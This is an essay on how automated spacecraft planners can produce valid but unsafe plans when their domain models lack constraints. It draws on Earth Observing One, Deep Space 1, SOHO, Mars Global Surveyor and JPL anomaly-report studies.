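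If the modelers keep the original rule, the planner rejects a six-minute overlap that the operators would accept on a nearly full battery, and cuts the transmission short. Somebody then has to fix the plan by hand every day, and the easiest remedy is to switch the constraint off. The people tracking the O-ring problem were under similar pressure. A Thiokol manager told the Commission that he had asked to close the problem because Marshall wanted to clear those that had been open for six months or more. One commissioner concluded that somebody "doesn't want to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews".

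If the modelers encode the waiver by deleting the constraint, a valid plan can include a 40-minute overlap in August on a half-empty battery. The planner may also use the exception far more often than the engineers intended. An operator might overlap the devices twice a month, while a planner that maximizes data return could do it on every pass.

A faithful version keeps the rule and adds the exception as an alternative:

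> for every x and y: Transmit(x) and Heat(y) → either x and y do not overlap, or the overlap lasts at most 10 minutes, begins with the battery at 80 percent or more, and ends by 30 June

Deep Space 1's planning language already allowed constraints with alternatives. The planner must compare the waiver's date with the time the activity will run, because it might plan on 29 June for an activity on 1 July. If the waiver has a condition that the planner can't check, such as an engineer's review of last week's voltages, the original rule should apply until somebody confirms that the review has happened.

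The formula still leaves out information that people need to manage the waiver. A full record for the invented case would look like this:

| Field | Content | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This transmitter and this heater, for up to 10 minutes | The planner extends the exception to other devices or longer overlaps |
| Expiry | 30 June | The exception outlasts the cold season |
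| Conditions | Battery at 80 percent or more at the start | The planner drains a weak battery |
| Rationale | The 15-minute battery test | Nobody withdraws the waiver when the battery ages |
| Approving authority | The mission manager | Nobody knows who can renew or cancel it |

The rationale should include the test's limits, such as the battery's age and temperature, because a bare argument for approval may be one-sided. Reviewers for the National Academies found in 1988 that the written case for keeping a critical item was the main input to Shuttle waiver decisions. They thought these documents leaned towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

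Separate records of each waiver will not show whether two of them are safe together. Suppose a second waiver lets the orbiter warm up a gyroscope while transmitting. Each exception may be safe alone, but a planner could use both at once and put three loads on the battery. The Shuttle program had a similar gap. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no office was responsible for assessing combined risks above the subsystem level. The orbiter's planning model therefore needs a limit on the total load, or a rule against using the two waivers together.

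A waiver request under NASA's current procedure would supply much of such a record, including the requirement, the departure from it, the justification and the measures for managing the risk. But the request would be written in prose and need not include an expiry date, and somebody would have to turn its conditions into tests that software can run. It is unclear whether any flown planner stores waivers as records of this kind. The closest of the tools already described is ConFRM, the space station prototype, which had a place for each constraint's rationale.

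## How can a plan pass every check and still be unsafe?

A single missing constraint can let a planner produce a dangerous plan, and the programs that check the plan often lack the same constraint.

### The subset argument

Let C be the set of constraints in the domain model, and C* the set that safety requires. V(C) is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint in C. A plan is valid if it belongs to V(C), and safe if it belongs to V(C*).

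Suppose C is a proper subset of C*, so that everything in the model is a real requirement but at least one requirement is missing. Any plan that satisfies all of C* also satisfies the smaller set C, so

> V(C*) ⊆ V(C)

Every safe plan is therefore valid. But some valid plans may be unsafe, because a plan can satisfy C and still break a constraint that the model lacks. All valid plans are safe only if the constraints in the model happen to imply the missing ones. For example, a model that never allows the camera and heater to run together doesn't need another rule against running them together at night.

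A soundness proof, like the one for Deep Space 1's basic procedure, guarantees only that a plan is in V(C). Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that, for software in general, a correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, and we have no theory of how the model relates to the world. Smith's example is the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software was correct would not have helped, because the designers had not predicted lunar reflections. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it partly because Khrushchev was in New York, a kind of fact that radar models don't include.

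Real models also contain constraints that safety does not require. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes two on Earth Observing One, a NASA imaging satellite with an onboard planner. In July 2004 the satellite failed to start a downlink because the model required certain voltage and current readings before the transceiver could be powered on, although those readings are meaningful only once it is on. In January 2005 the planner dropped a ground contact because operators had switched the transceiver on by hand, and the model did not allow it to go from "on" to "on".

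Both errors were found because an expected contact did not happen, and in both cases the team deleted the constraint. A missing constraint is harder to notice this way because the plan goes ahead as expected. Corrections made in flight may therefore remove constraints from a model more often than they add them.

### Why a planner may reach the gap before people do

Operators tend to take a sequence that worked before and change only what they need to, so they rarely explore everything the rules allow. If the old sequence respected an unwritten constraint, the new one probably does too, even if nobody remembers the constraint. A planner builds its plan from goals and constraints, so its plans won't tend to resemble earlier sequences unless someone designs it that way.

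Sometimes operators habitually ask a particular colleague. The 2020 command checklist for IBEX, a NASA satellite that studies the edge of the solar system, gives general guidelines for eclipses, such as keeping the transmitter off from 30 minutes before an eclipse until it ends. But the recommendations of one named engineer, who has his own diagnostic tool, override these guidelines. A planner with only the general guidelines would lack his advice.

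Optimization makes a missing constraint more dangerous. Suppose a planner maximizes the number of pictures, and the best plan that passes every check takes 12 while the best safe plan takes 10. A perfect optimizer will return a 12-picture plan, which must be unsafe because no safe plan takes more than 10. The same happens whenever including the missing constraint would lower the best achievable score. Many unwritten limits would lower it. Waiting for an instrument to cool, for example, takes time that the spacecraft could use for another picture.

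Earth Observing One shows how far an optimizing planner can move from past practice. *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) explains that the satellite's 2004 planning software automated the existing way of working, in which the satellite took one or two images, then turned back to point straight down and switched its instruments off. An upgrade in 2008 and 2009 allowed up to four images in a row. In test schedules for four weeks, it raised the average from 130 images a week to 217.

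Taking images close together lets heat build up in Hyperion, one of the satellite's two main instruments. The engineers had records of thousands of images, but never more than two in a row, so they ran a flight experiment that simulated three runs of four images. They also found that a simple thermal model, which gave each image a fixed cool-down period, became very inaccurate when many images were taken close together. The engineers knew that heat was a limit and investigated it. If they hadn't, the new scheduler would have regularly put the instrument into conditions that had never occurred under the old one.

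The argument is weaker for planners with less freedom. Chien and colleagues say that space operations discourage novel sequences for safety reasons, and that most planners in the field are therefore hierarchical. A hierarchical planner breaks each goal into smaller activities using recipes that engineers wrote in advance, which makes its plans more repeatable and easier to test. If the recipes follow past practice, they also follow many of its unwritten constraints. However, a recipe for taking a picture may not specify how soon the next picture can follow. People also depart from past practice without a planner, as NASA did when it launched Challenger in the cold.

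### A worked example

In *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) write that most errors in planning systems have turned out to be in the domain models. A paper in the volume they edited reports that, for thermal reasons, Hyperion cannot stay on for more than 19 minutes. The following example uses that real limit, but everything else in it is invented.

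Suppose the operators also leave the instrument off for an hour between sessions. Nobody wrote this down, because the targets had always been far enough apart. The instrument warms by 1 degree a minute when on and cools by 0.3 degrees a minute when off. Damage begins at 25 degrees above its resting temperature. An 18-minute session heats it to 18 degrees above resting, and an hour off returns it to resting.

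Then scientists request two targets that are close together, and the planner schedules 18 minutes on, 3 minutes off and 18 minutes on. The instrument cools only to 17.1 degrees above resting before the second session. It passes the damage threshold about eight minutes into that session and finishes at 35.1 degrees. The plan goes through four checks:

| Check | What it examines | What it finds | Result |
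|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Length of each session in the plan | 18 minutes and 18 minutes | The plan is valid |
| Executive, the program that sends the commands | Whether the instrument is off before each switch-on, and how long it then stays on | Off both times, then on for 18 minutes | It sends the commands |
| Test oracle | Time from each switch-on command to the next switch-off | 18 minutes and 18 minutes | The plan passes |
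| Fault-protection timer | Minutes since the last switch-on | Counts to 18, resets, counts to 18 again | It never trips |

These checks all work correctly, but each measures the length of a single session, and the damage depends on heat left over from the session before, so a fifth check of the same kind would not help.

The safety analysis for the real satellite has a similar pattern. For the hazard of instruments overheating "from being left on too long", it lists safeguards in ground operations, the planner, the executive and the flight software, and all four concern how long an instrument stays on. But Tran and colleagues report that the satellite's fault protection also monitored Hyperion's temperature and would shut the instrument down above a maximum. That check could have caught the invented plan because it measures temperature directly, so nobody has to foresee how the heat will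 build up. The mission would still have lost part of the second observation, and the satellite's engineers did not want to rely on fault protection, which they knew was not foolproof.

Even someone who notices the problem can easily write the wrong constraint. A modeler might calculate that 37 minutes off is enough between two 18-minute sessions, since the second would peak at 24.9 degrees. But a third session after another 37 minutes would peak at about 32, because the instrument doesn't cool all the way to its resting temperature between sessions. An indefinite series of sessions needs gaps of a full hour, which the operators had been leaving, perhaps without knowing why.

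### When checks share an omission

The four checks in the example all miss the hazard because the people who wrote them worked from the same 19-minute rule. Deriving one check from another can expose translation errors, which was one purpose of the Remote Agent's test oracles and of the checks that engineers generated from the planner's model on Earth Observing One. But it can't supply a constraint missing from the source. Neither can writing a checker from scratch if its author uses the same documents or asks the same experts.

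People also tend to overlook what a document leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, researchers showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the branches, both students and experienced garage mechanics largely overlooked what was missing. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

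*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) cites fault-tree experiments in which people with an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people with no description. If the same is true of flight rules, showing reviewers the model's list of constraints could make its omissions harder to notice. Participants in those experiments judged the causes of breakdowns, though, which is not quite the same task as reviewing a planning model.

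A second review finds far fewer additional missing constraints when the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a model lacks 100 constraints and each review finds 90 of them on average. The table shows how many would remain, on average, under three assumptions.

| How the reviews miss constraints | Left after one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
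| No reviewer can find a certain 5, and they miss the others independently | 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| All miss the same 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The result in the middle row can occur even if the reviewers never influenced each other, because five of the constraints are in none of the documents that any of them read. Unwritten constraints are likely to be like these five, so a mission that wants to find them would probably gain more from adding one reviewer with different experience than from adding several who use the same rulebook.

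Agreement between reviewers can also give false reassurance. A common way to estimate the total number of constraints, including undiscovered ones, is to multiply the numbers that two reviewers found and divide by the number that both found. Suppose there are 100 constraints and each reviewer finds 90. If their misses are independent, they find about 81 in common, and the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100, which is correct. If they find the same 90, the estimate is 90, which implies that nothing is left to find. If neither reviewer could have found five of the constraints, and their misses among the other 95 are independent, the estimate is about 95, which leaves out those five.

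### Why coverage cannot count an absent constraint

Engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, which for a planner could be the share of the model's constraints, or of possible input combinations, that the tests exercise. In the worked example, tests with sessions of 5, 19 and 20 minutes would exercise the model's only constraint on how long the instrument can run, so constraint coverage for the instrument would be 100 percent. The share of C* that the model contains would be a more useful figure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing C*.

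Counting combinations of inputs has the same limitation. The engineers of Earth Observing One calculated that testing every combination of their parameters, with just one normal and one failure value for each, would take 2³⁶ runs, or more than 68 billion, at a few hours per run. If they had completed every run and then identified a 37th parameter that mattered, the number of combinations would have doubled, and their tests would have covered only half of them.

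A test can even run the dangerous plan and record a pass. A random test generator could easily produce two sessions three minutes apart, but the test oracle would pass them because it has no rule about the gap. A simulator that calculated the instrument's temperature could reveal the problem if somebody compared the result with a temperature limit and the simulator did not share the model's mistake. On Earth Observing One, the testbed had no transceiver, and the simulation always kept the transceiver's voltage and current at their "on" values, so testing did not catch the faulty voltage constraint that later blocked the downlink.

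### The qualification problem

So far, the missing constraint has been one that somebody could have written down. In the 1970s the computer scientist John McCarthy asked more generally whether anyone could ever list all the conditions an action needs, a difficulty he called the qualification problem. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to use, and people can still think of others.

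Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* discusses the classic example of a car that won't start if there is a potato in the tail pipe. Drivers don't check for one, and checking wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody could put a potato there while the driver was walking to the door. To get anything done, people have to assume that unlikely obstacles are absent until they have reason to think otherwise.

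McCarthy proposed circumscription as a formal version of that assumption. In the boat example, it lets a program conclude that the only obstacles to crossing are those that follow from the facts it has. McCarthy was clear that this conclusion is a conjecture, correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Treating a valid plan as safe involves the same conjecture, although it usually isn't explicit in planning software.

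McCarthy also imagines someone answering a puzzle about crossing a river by boat with a proposal to walk to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. A planner can't use a bridge that isn't in its model, but it can schedule two familiar activities three minutes apart.

In McCarthy's example, the missing condition makes the action fail. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005), a survey of methods for checking plans as they run, explains that modeling errors like this can make the world differ from the planner's predictions, which gives the software a chance to notice and replan. But in the cooling example, both pictures might arrive on time while the instrument was being damaged. If the model makes no prediction about temperature, the monitoring software has no mismatch to detect.

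Engineers may not need a complete list of constraints. Leveson considers absolute completeness possibly unnecessary and probably unattainable, since the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. In her view, a specification has to be *sufficiently* complete, meaning that it separates acceptable designs from unacceptable ones in the respects that matter. For a safety-critical system, engineers can identify those respects by analyzing its hazards.

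This is a good reply, particularly for spacecraft. A spacecraft has a fixed set of commands and a limited number of parts, and nobody can walk up to it and tamper with it. There are also far fewer hazards than ways of causing them. A single constraint on Hyperion's predicted temperature would cover any pattern of sessions, as long as the prediction was accurate. Engineers who constrain the hazard itself therefore don't need separate rules for many of the circumstances that could cause it.

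It is harder to know when the list is sufficient. Leveson and her colleagues developed about 60 criteria for finding gaps in requirements. One is that software must have a defined response to every possible input and to the absence of any input. Trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported the criteria's usefulness. But many important conditions depend on the particular application, and Leveson leaves it to systems engineers to make sure the safety constraints themselves are complete. Those engineers can all miss the same constraint, as other reviewers can. Spacecraft parts are also often one of a kind, so engineers may have little experience of how they behave.

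How operators use the spacecraft also affects whether a list of constraints is sufficient. On Earth Observing One, the fixed cool-down period was too inaccurate for long runs of images, but it might have been good enough while the satellite took only one or two at a time. A team that gives its planner more freedom therefore has to review the constraints again, even if the spacecraft hasn't changed.

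## How often do unknown constraints surface in flight?

Operators usually discover an unknown constraint when a spacecraft does something they did not expect. JPL's operators write a report when that happens. Two JPL engineers, Robyn Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, read hundreds of these reports and found that about one in ten revealed a requirement that nobody had recognized before.

People prepared nearly all the commands on the missions studied. One of them, Deep Space 1, ran briefly under the Remote Agent, but the counts don't separate out that period. The figures therefore show how often human operators ran into missing constraints, and an automated planner's rate could be quite different.

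### What the reports record

Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, compared two sets of anomaly reports. Testers wrote 463 reports while preparing the Mars Exploration Rovers for launch in 2003. Flight teams wrote nearly 200 about seven spacecraft already in space: Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini, Mars Climate Orbiter, Deep Space 1, Mars Polar Lander and Stardust. The test set includes every available report, but the flight set includes only those the projects had ranked as critical.

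Operators write an anomaly report whenever the system behaves differently from what they expected, even if the software works as its designers intended. The reports therefore record misunderstandings as well as faults, along with some near misses in which fault protection or luck prevented a serious failure.

Lutz and Mikulski classified each report using Orthogonal Defect Classification, a method adapted from IBM. They recorded the activity under way, the trigger (the condition that made the problem appear), the target (what people changed in response) and the type of change. A report might have "hardware failure" as its trigger, "flight software" as its target and "function or algorithm" as its type. They each classified every report separately, then resolved their disagreements about the classifications. Neither worked on the testing or operation of these spacecraft.

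They used the target and type to find the reports that involved a new or misunderstood requirement, and sorted those by how the project had responded:

| What the project did | Testing | Flight | Where the knowledge went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the flight software to meet a new requirement | 46 | 11 | The spacecraft's own software |
| Changed a procedure to meet a new requirement | 3 | 7 | Operating practice |
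| Corrected the documents after a misunderstanding | 5 | 1 | A flight rule or design document |
| Changed nothing after a misunderstanding | 26 | 4 | The closed report, and people's memories |

New requirements account for 49 of the 463 test reports and 18 of the flight reports, or roughly 10 percent of each. The similarity may be a coincidence, because only one set includes minor problems.

The counts also depend on where the analysts drew the lines. An earlier version, Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, lists three corrected documents in flight. Two of those were procedures that operators had rewritten to explain a known constraint better. The same paper covers only the first 326 test reports, 35 of which led to new software requirements. The next 137 reports added 11 more, so testers were still finding missing requirements at nearly the same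 rate. (The comparison is rough, since some reports seem to have changed category between the two versions.)

A crude estimate from the flight figures is that about two new requirements emerged every three years for each spacecraft. By August 2001, when the paper's largest set of flight reports ends, the seven spacecraft had flown for a combined total of about 27 years, and 18 new requirements had emerged. The total includes the two spacecraft lost at Mars in 1999 only up to their loss. The estimate covers only requirements that emerged through a critical anomaly, so the rate for all new requirements was presumably higher.

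### What the missions had missed

Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* describes the 11 flight anomalies that led to new software requirements. Seven involved rare events. On one spacecraft, both units of a redundant pair failed, which flooded a message queue and restarted the computer. On another, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft, and it had difficulty determining its position. In six of the 11, the anomaly triggered fault protection or a safe mode, and the team learned of the requirement by working out why.

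Hardware accounted for the other four. For example, a damaged solar panel couldn't deploy as planned, and noise from a nearby antenna corrupted some sensor readings. In a case like the solar panel, the constraint did not exist until the hardware broke, so no interview or document search before launch could have found it, and a domain model that was correct when written would have become wrong.

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that these anomalies exposed missing requirements and only rarely incorrect ones. They doubted that better requirements work during development could easily have prevented these omissions, since the missing requirements involved subtle or unlikely circumstances. But they thought thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning would still be worth the cost.

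The misunderstandings matter for planning too, because a modeler could easily share them. One hardware unit held commands sent while it was off and executed them when it restarted, as the specification required, but a tester had assumed it would reject them. A domain model that treated those commands as having no effect would have allowed the planner to send them, perhaps hours before they executed. On one spacecraft in flight, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. A modeler who relied on the command names would have reversed their effects in the model.

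Most of these misunderstandings led to no correction. Lutz and Mikulski singled out the 26 in testing because the same confusion could recur in flight. It is not known whether such confusions do recur if nobody corrects them, and Lutz and Mikulski note that no project has volunteered to find out. They did find one test report in which the contents were described as a "rediscovery".

### Why a fix by procedure matters to a planner

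The projects changed a procedure to handle 3 of 49 new requirements in testing and 7 of 18 in flight. These numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that updating flight software on a distant spacecraft is expensive and could introduce new faults, while operators can change a procedure the next day.

One of the seven cases began when a team sent two streams of data at the same time and ran into a problem. The team realized that only one stream should ever be in progress, and adopted a procedure to that effect. In the notation of the Deep Space 1 examples, the constraint would be:

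> for every x and y: Send(x) and Send(y), where x and y are different → x and y do not overlap

A planner could easily enforce this constraint, but the procedure is written for people, and nothing in the flight software prevents the overlap. If a planner took over the following year with a model based on the original design documents, the model would include both transfers but no rule to keep them apart. The planner might even schedule them together to save time.

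If the team had changed the flight software to hold back the second stream, the spacecraft would have been safe even without the constraint in the planner, though the schedule might have shown the wrong finish time for the second transfer. A procedural fix therefore leaves more for the domain modeler to find than a software fix does, and a larger share of the fixes in flight were procedural.

Another of the seven cases would be harder to encode. A spacecraft performed an aerobraking maneuver twice because operators had loaded software too early, into an area of memory that was still in use. This appears to be the incident described in NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Aerobraking Extra Burn Anomaly (1997)* (1998). The mission had installed a new version of its ground software a day early without properly reviewing the consequences, and the new version was incompatible with the software on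 board. NASA concluded that the teams writing command sequences must be told about such changes, and that their sequences must match the layout of the spacecraft's memory. A planning model that covers turns, burns and pictures may have no way to represent an area of memory, so someone would have to extend it before adding the constraint.

Probably more than seven constraints ended up in procedures. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified a slightly larger set of 199 critical flight anomalies. Procedures were the most common type of fix, with 58 cases, and in 41 of these the team wrote or updated a procedure. Some of the 41 may have been instructions for recovering from a fault, which wouldn't restrict a plan, and others may have concerned ground equipment, so 41 is an upper limit.

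Only 36 of the 199 anomalies, or 18 percent, occurred during launch, landing, arrival at a planet or another critical phase. The rest occurred in quieter periods, when missions are more likely to let a planner set the schedule.

### Procedures that people forget or ignore

In the remaining 17 of the 58 cases, a suitable procedure already existed but nobody used it, usually because it had not reached the people who needed it. The same paper concludes that anomalies did not result from failure to follow procedures, which is hard to reconcile with its own count. Other papers by the same authors take the problem more seriously, warning that a procedure works only if operators know about it and follow it every time. They advise missions to put new requirements into software where they can, and call it "overly optimistic" to ask users to avoid a scenario when a mistake would have severe consequences.

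Planners have an advantage here because they apply an encoded constraint to every plan. The 17 unused procedures are representative of the failures that encoding could prevent. In one flight anomaly, the operators had not consulted a constraint that was already in the flight rules.

Lutz and Mikulski also warned that people leave during a long mission and take their knowledge of the requirements with them, so a constraint that exists only as a procedure becomes riskier with time. They thought procedural fixes might be reasonable on a short mission, such as one to Mars lasting months, and riskier on a seven-year flight to Saturn followed by years of observations. The distinction is sensible, but missions often last longer than planned. Mars Global Surveyor, one of the seven spacecraft in their study, operated for ten years.

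They recommended that missions trace each requirement to the procedure that enforces it and record the reasons. A modeler with this record could check which procedures restrict what the planner may schedule. Without it, the modeler would have to infer the constraints from instructions such as "wait for the first transfer to finish", which may not show whether waiting is essential or merely convenient.

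### SOHO: a rule that stopped at an email

SOHO, a European-built solar observatory that NASA operated, lost contact with Earth on 25 June 1998. People had written all the command sequences involved. The NASA/ESA inquiry (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and traced the loss to errors on the ground, including one omitted command.

The spacecraft had three gyroscopes for measuring its roll. If something went wrong, it would enter an emergency mode that kept it facing the Sun, and in that mode it relied on Gyro A. Gyroscopes wear out, so the operators spun Gyro A down when they did not need it. An onboard function could spin it up again in an emergency, but the sequence that woke the gyroscopes for use also disabled that function. This created a constraint:

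> Any sequence that spins down Gyro A must also re-enable the function that spins it up in an emergency.

An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which led SOHO's construction, had explained this rule by email while the operators were revising their gyroscope procedures. The standard shutdown sequence followed the rule. But in February 1997 the operations team gave a different sequence, A_CONFIG_N, an option to spin down Gyro A and left out the command that re-enabled the function. The board attributed the omission to the person who made the change not knowing the system well enough. Nobody outside the operations team knew about the change.

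The faulty option went unused for 16 months. In April and September 1997, the team calibrated the gyroscopes the day before a maneuver and shut them down with the standard sequence. In June 1998, a scheduling problem with the ground antennas led the team to put the calibration and the maneuver on the same day, and the new script used the option in A_CONFIG_N.

That evening an unrelated error in another sequence made Gyro B, which monitored the spacecraft for excessive roll, report 20 times the true rate. SOHO entered its emergency mode with Gyro A still stopped. The operators corrected Gyro B's setting and began the recovery, but the control system took its readings from the stopped Gyro A and fired thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist. When Gyro B correctly reported the resulting spin, the operators decided that it was faulty and switched it off. They lost contact about five and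 a half hours after the first emergency. According to the board, they could have prevented the loss at any point in that time by checking whether Gyro A was spinning.

SOHO's recovery took months. In December, ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) reported that all the instruments were on and collecting good data, but that the spacecraft no longer had a backup roll gyroscope.

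An engineer had written the rule about Gyro A in an email, and the standard sequence followed it, so it was not strictly an unwritten constraint. But some people who needed to know the rule did not, as with the launch constraint on Challenger's booster joints.

A planner would have had the same problem if its model used the mission's named sequences as activities, which is a natural design. A_CONFIG_N kept its name when its function changed, and the board noted that someone reading the list of names in the script would not have seen that Gyro A had been spun down. A domain model written before February 1997 would still have represented the old version, so a plan could have satisfied every constraint while the sequence did something the model did not include.

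The inquiry also found that the people who understood the spacecraft could not properly check the commands. Operators had left and their replacements had fewer opportunities for training, so the team relied on two representatives of ESA and Matra Marconi who knew the design well. Neither knew the computer language the team used to write its sequences. Planning models carry the same risk, because an engineer who knows a constraint may be unable to read the model and see that it is missing.

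### Mars Global Surveyor: a hazard in the safe response

The loss of Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 is weaker evidence about knowledge that failed to reach the people writing commands. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a small correction. In September 2005 the operators updated an antenna setting in the spacecraft's two control systems, with slightly different precision in each. The difference was harmless, but they later noticed it and, in June 2006, tried to make the two copies match. They sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses, which disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction the antenna would point in an emergency.

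Nothing went wrong for five months. On 2 November, operators sent routine commands to move the solar panels, which helped control the spacecraft's temperature. One panel drove against its mechanical stop, and fault protection wrongly flagged it as stuck. The spacecraft turned to an emergency attitude that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software misclassified the overheating as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not support the spacecraft alone. Both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so the operators could not see what was happening.

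People prepared these commands too, but a planner with a complete set of constraints could have scheduled the same panel movement. The panel limits were supposed to be in force, and nobody knew that they weren't. Adding a constraint would not have corrected this false information about the spacecraft's state.

The loss did expose a missing constraint elsewhere, in the programmed safety response, which did not ensure that the spacecraft's orientation was thermally safe, according to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. NASA's board does not identify anyone who knew about the hazard and failed to pass it on, so the constraint may have been unknown rather than unwritten.

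The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, but thought such cuts could increase risk. It also criticized the mission for not assessing the risks of normal staff turnover. Lutz and Mikulski had warned of a similar risk two years before the loss, though the board did not show that anyone who left had taken knowledge of a relevant constraint with them.

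### More recent incidents, and the missing planners

The most recent broad survey, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly, 31 of them on spacecraft. In 22 of the 55 incidents (40 percent), additional code would have prevented the problem, at least in hindsight. This category includes missing requirements. Prokop judged that 16 percent of the 55 incidents arose from something the project could not reasonably have known in advance.

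These shares are much higher than the 10 percent in the JPL reports, but they measure something different. Prokop's teams collected well-documented incidents, most of them serious, and asked whether extra software could have averted each one. Lutz and Mikulski started from every test report, or every critical flight report, and looked at what the project had changed. Prokop also calls the judgments subjective. The teams counted SOHO as a case of missing code but not Mars Global Surveyor, even though a check for a thermally safe attitude might have saved it.

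Even so, the survey suggests that missing requirements persisted after the 1990s. It includes two spacecraft lost in 2023 because of missing code: ispace's Hakuto-R lunar lander, whose software rejected its altitude data during the descent, and a space tug that spun out of control. Prokop recommends reserving some tests for unusual conditions and unexpected inputs, which might reveal missing code. The Aerospace Corporation's *Lessons from Mistakes* lists overlooked requirements among the simple engineering errors behind most satellite failures.

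None of the 55 entries describes an automated planner producing a harmful plan because its model lacked a constraint. This is only mildly reassuring, since the list concentrates on serious incidents and would probably leave out a missed ground contact like those Earth Observing One's planner caused. More importantly, few spacecraft have flown with planners, and most of the listed incidents happened to systems that had none.

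A flight record with no violations would prove little about whether constraints are missing. Suppose that Perseverance's onboard planner had handled 400 plans and none had violated a missing constraint. If each plan had the same independent chance p of a violation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That is still 5 percent when p is 0.0075, so the record would be compatible with a violation in one plan out of every 133. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because one day's plan on Mars resembles the next, and 400 similar plans might never create the conditions in which the missing constraint matters.

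### What anomaly reports leave out

Anomaly reports contain no count of successful plans. Lutz and Mikulski did not record how many command sequences each mission sent, so their estimate of two new requirements every three years can't be used to work out the risk in a single plan. The reports were also spread unevenly across missions. Three of the seven spacecraft accounted for 149 of the 199 critical reports, while two accounted for only eight each. A spacecraft with few reports may have been simpler, flown for less time, or had a team that wrote fewer reports. Lutz and Mikulski chose projects whose teams had filled in the database consistently. This helps, but it leaves missions with poor records out of the sample.

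A report also depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to record it. JPL's system accepted near misses, but an operator who caught a dangerous command before sending it might have corrected it without filing a report. The space station controller who had doubts about the water in Parmitano's helmet did not file one. Slow damage can also go unrecognized. If a spacecraft runs an instrument slightly too hot for years, the instrument may fail early without anyone connecting the failure to the plans.

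The largest gap concerns constraints that operators have never violated. In the earlier example, the unwritten hour between Hyperion sessions would never have led to an anomaly report while operators kept to it. The database will contain less evidence of an unwritten constraint when operators are better at following it. The JPL studies therefore mostly count constraints that were unknown or misunderstood, and can't be used to estimate how many unwritten ones operators were obeying.

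A planner doesn't share the operators' habits, so a mission's anomaly rate under human control could be a poor predictor of the rate in its first months under a planner.

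## How did the builders of onboard planners search for missing constraints?

Anomaly reports seldom contain the limits that operators have always respected, so the engineers who built onboard planners had to look for those limits elsewhere. Two teams described their search in detail. One built the Remote Agent's planner for Deep Space 1 and did most of the work before launch. The other built the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which began running on Earth Observing One in 2003, after operators had flown the satellite for about three years. Both teams tested heavily against the constraints they had, but only some of their steps could have revealed an unwritten one.

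### A model built around scenarios

*Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft* (1997) describes the development of the Deep Space 1 planner on a compressed schedule, inside a much larger software project. Smith, Rajan and Muscettola considered how to acquire and validate a planner's knowledge an open problem. To limit the job, the team modeled only "active cruise", in which the spacecraft fires its ion engine for long periods and stops every few days to photograph asteroids for navigation and to communicate with Earth. The model had 11 kinds of executable activity, covering the engine, the camera, turns and simulated faults.

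Two scenarios set out what the software would have to do. In the first, which lasted 12 hours, the spacecraft followed a plan made on the ground and photographed asteroids without using its engine. The second lasted six days and added thrusting, onboard planning and several simulated failures. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the team designed both scenarios in mid-1997 and used them for all its testing until March 1999.

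Scenarios can help experts remember constraints. An engineer who goes through an observation step by step has a reason to mention what must happen before the camera takes a picture. But scenarios also narrow the search, because nobody has to think about combinations of activities that the scenario doesn't contain.

### Checking plans against two lists

The planning team wrote a small set of requirements in formal logic and translated them into English. Engineers responsible for the spacecraft and its subsystems reviewed the English for accuracy and completeness. Feather and Smith's test oracle, the "planchecker", loaded each finished plan into a database and checked it against the formal requirements. It also checked the plan against the more than 200 constraints in the planner's model, which a program automatically translated into database queries. Checking a typical plan took about two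 minutes.

Checking a plan against the model's constraints can reveal that the planning software failed to enforce one of them, but not that the model is wrong. Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself." Checking plans against the separate requirements could expose a missing constraint. If the engineers had listed a limit that the modelers forgot, the oracle would have rejected any plan that broke it.

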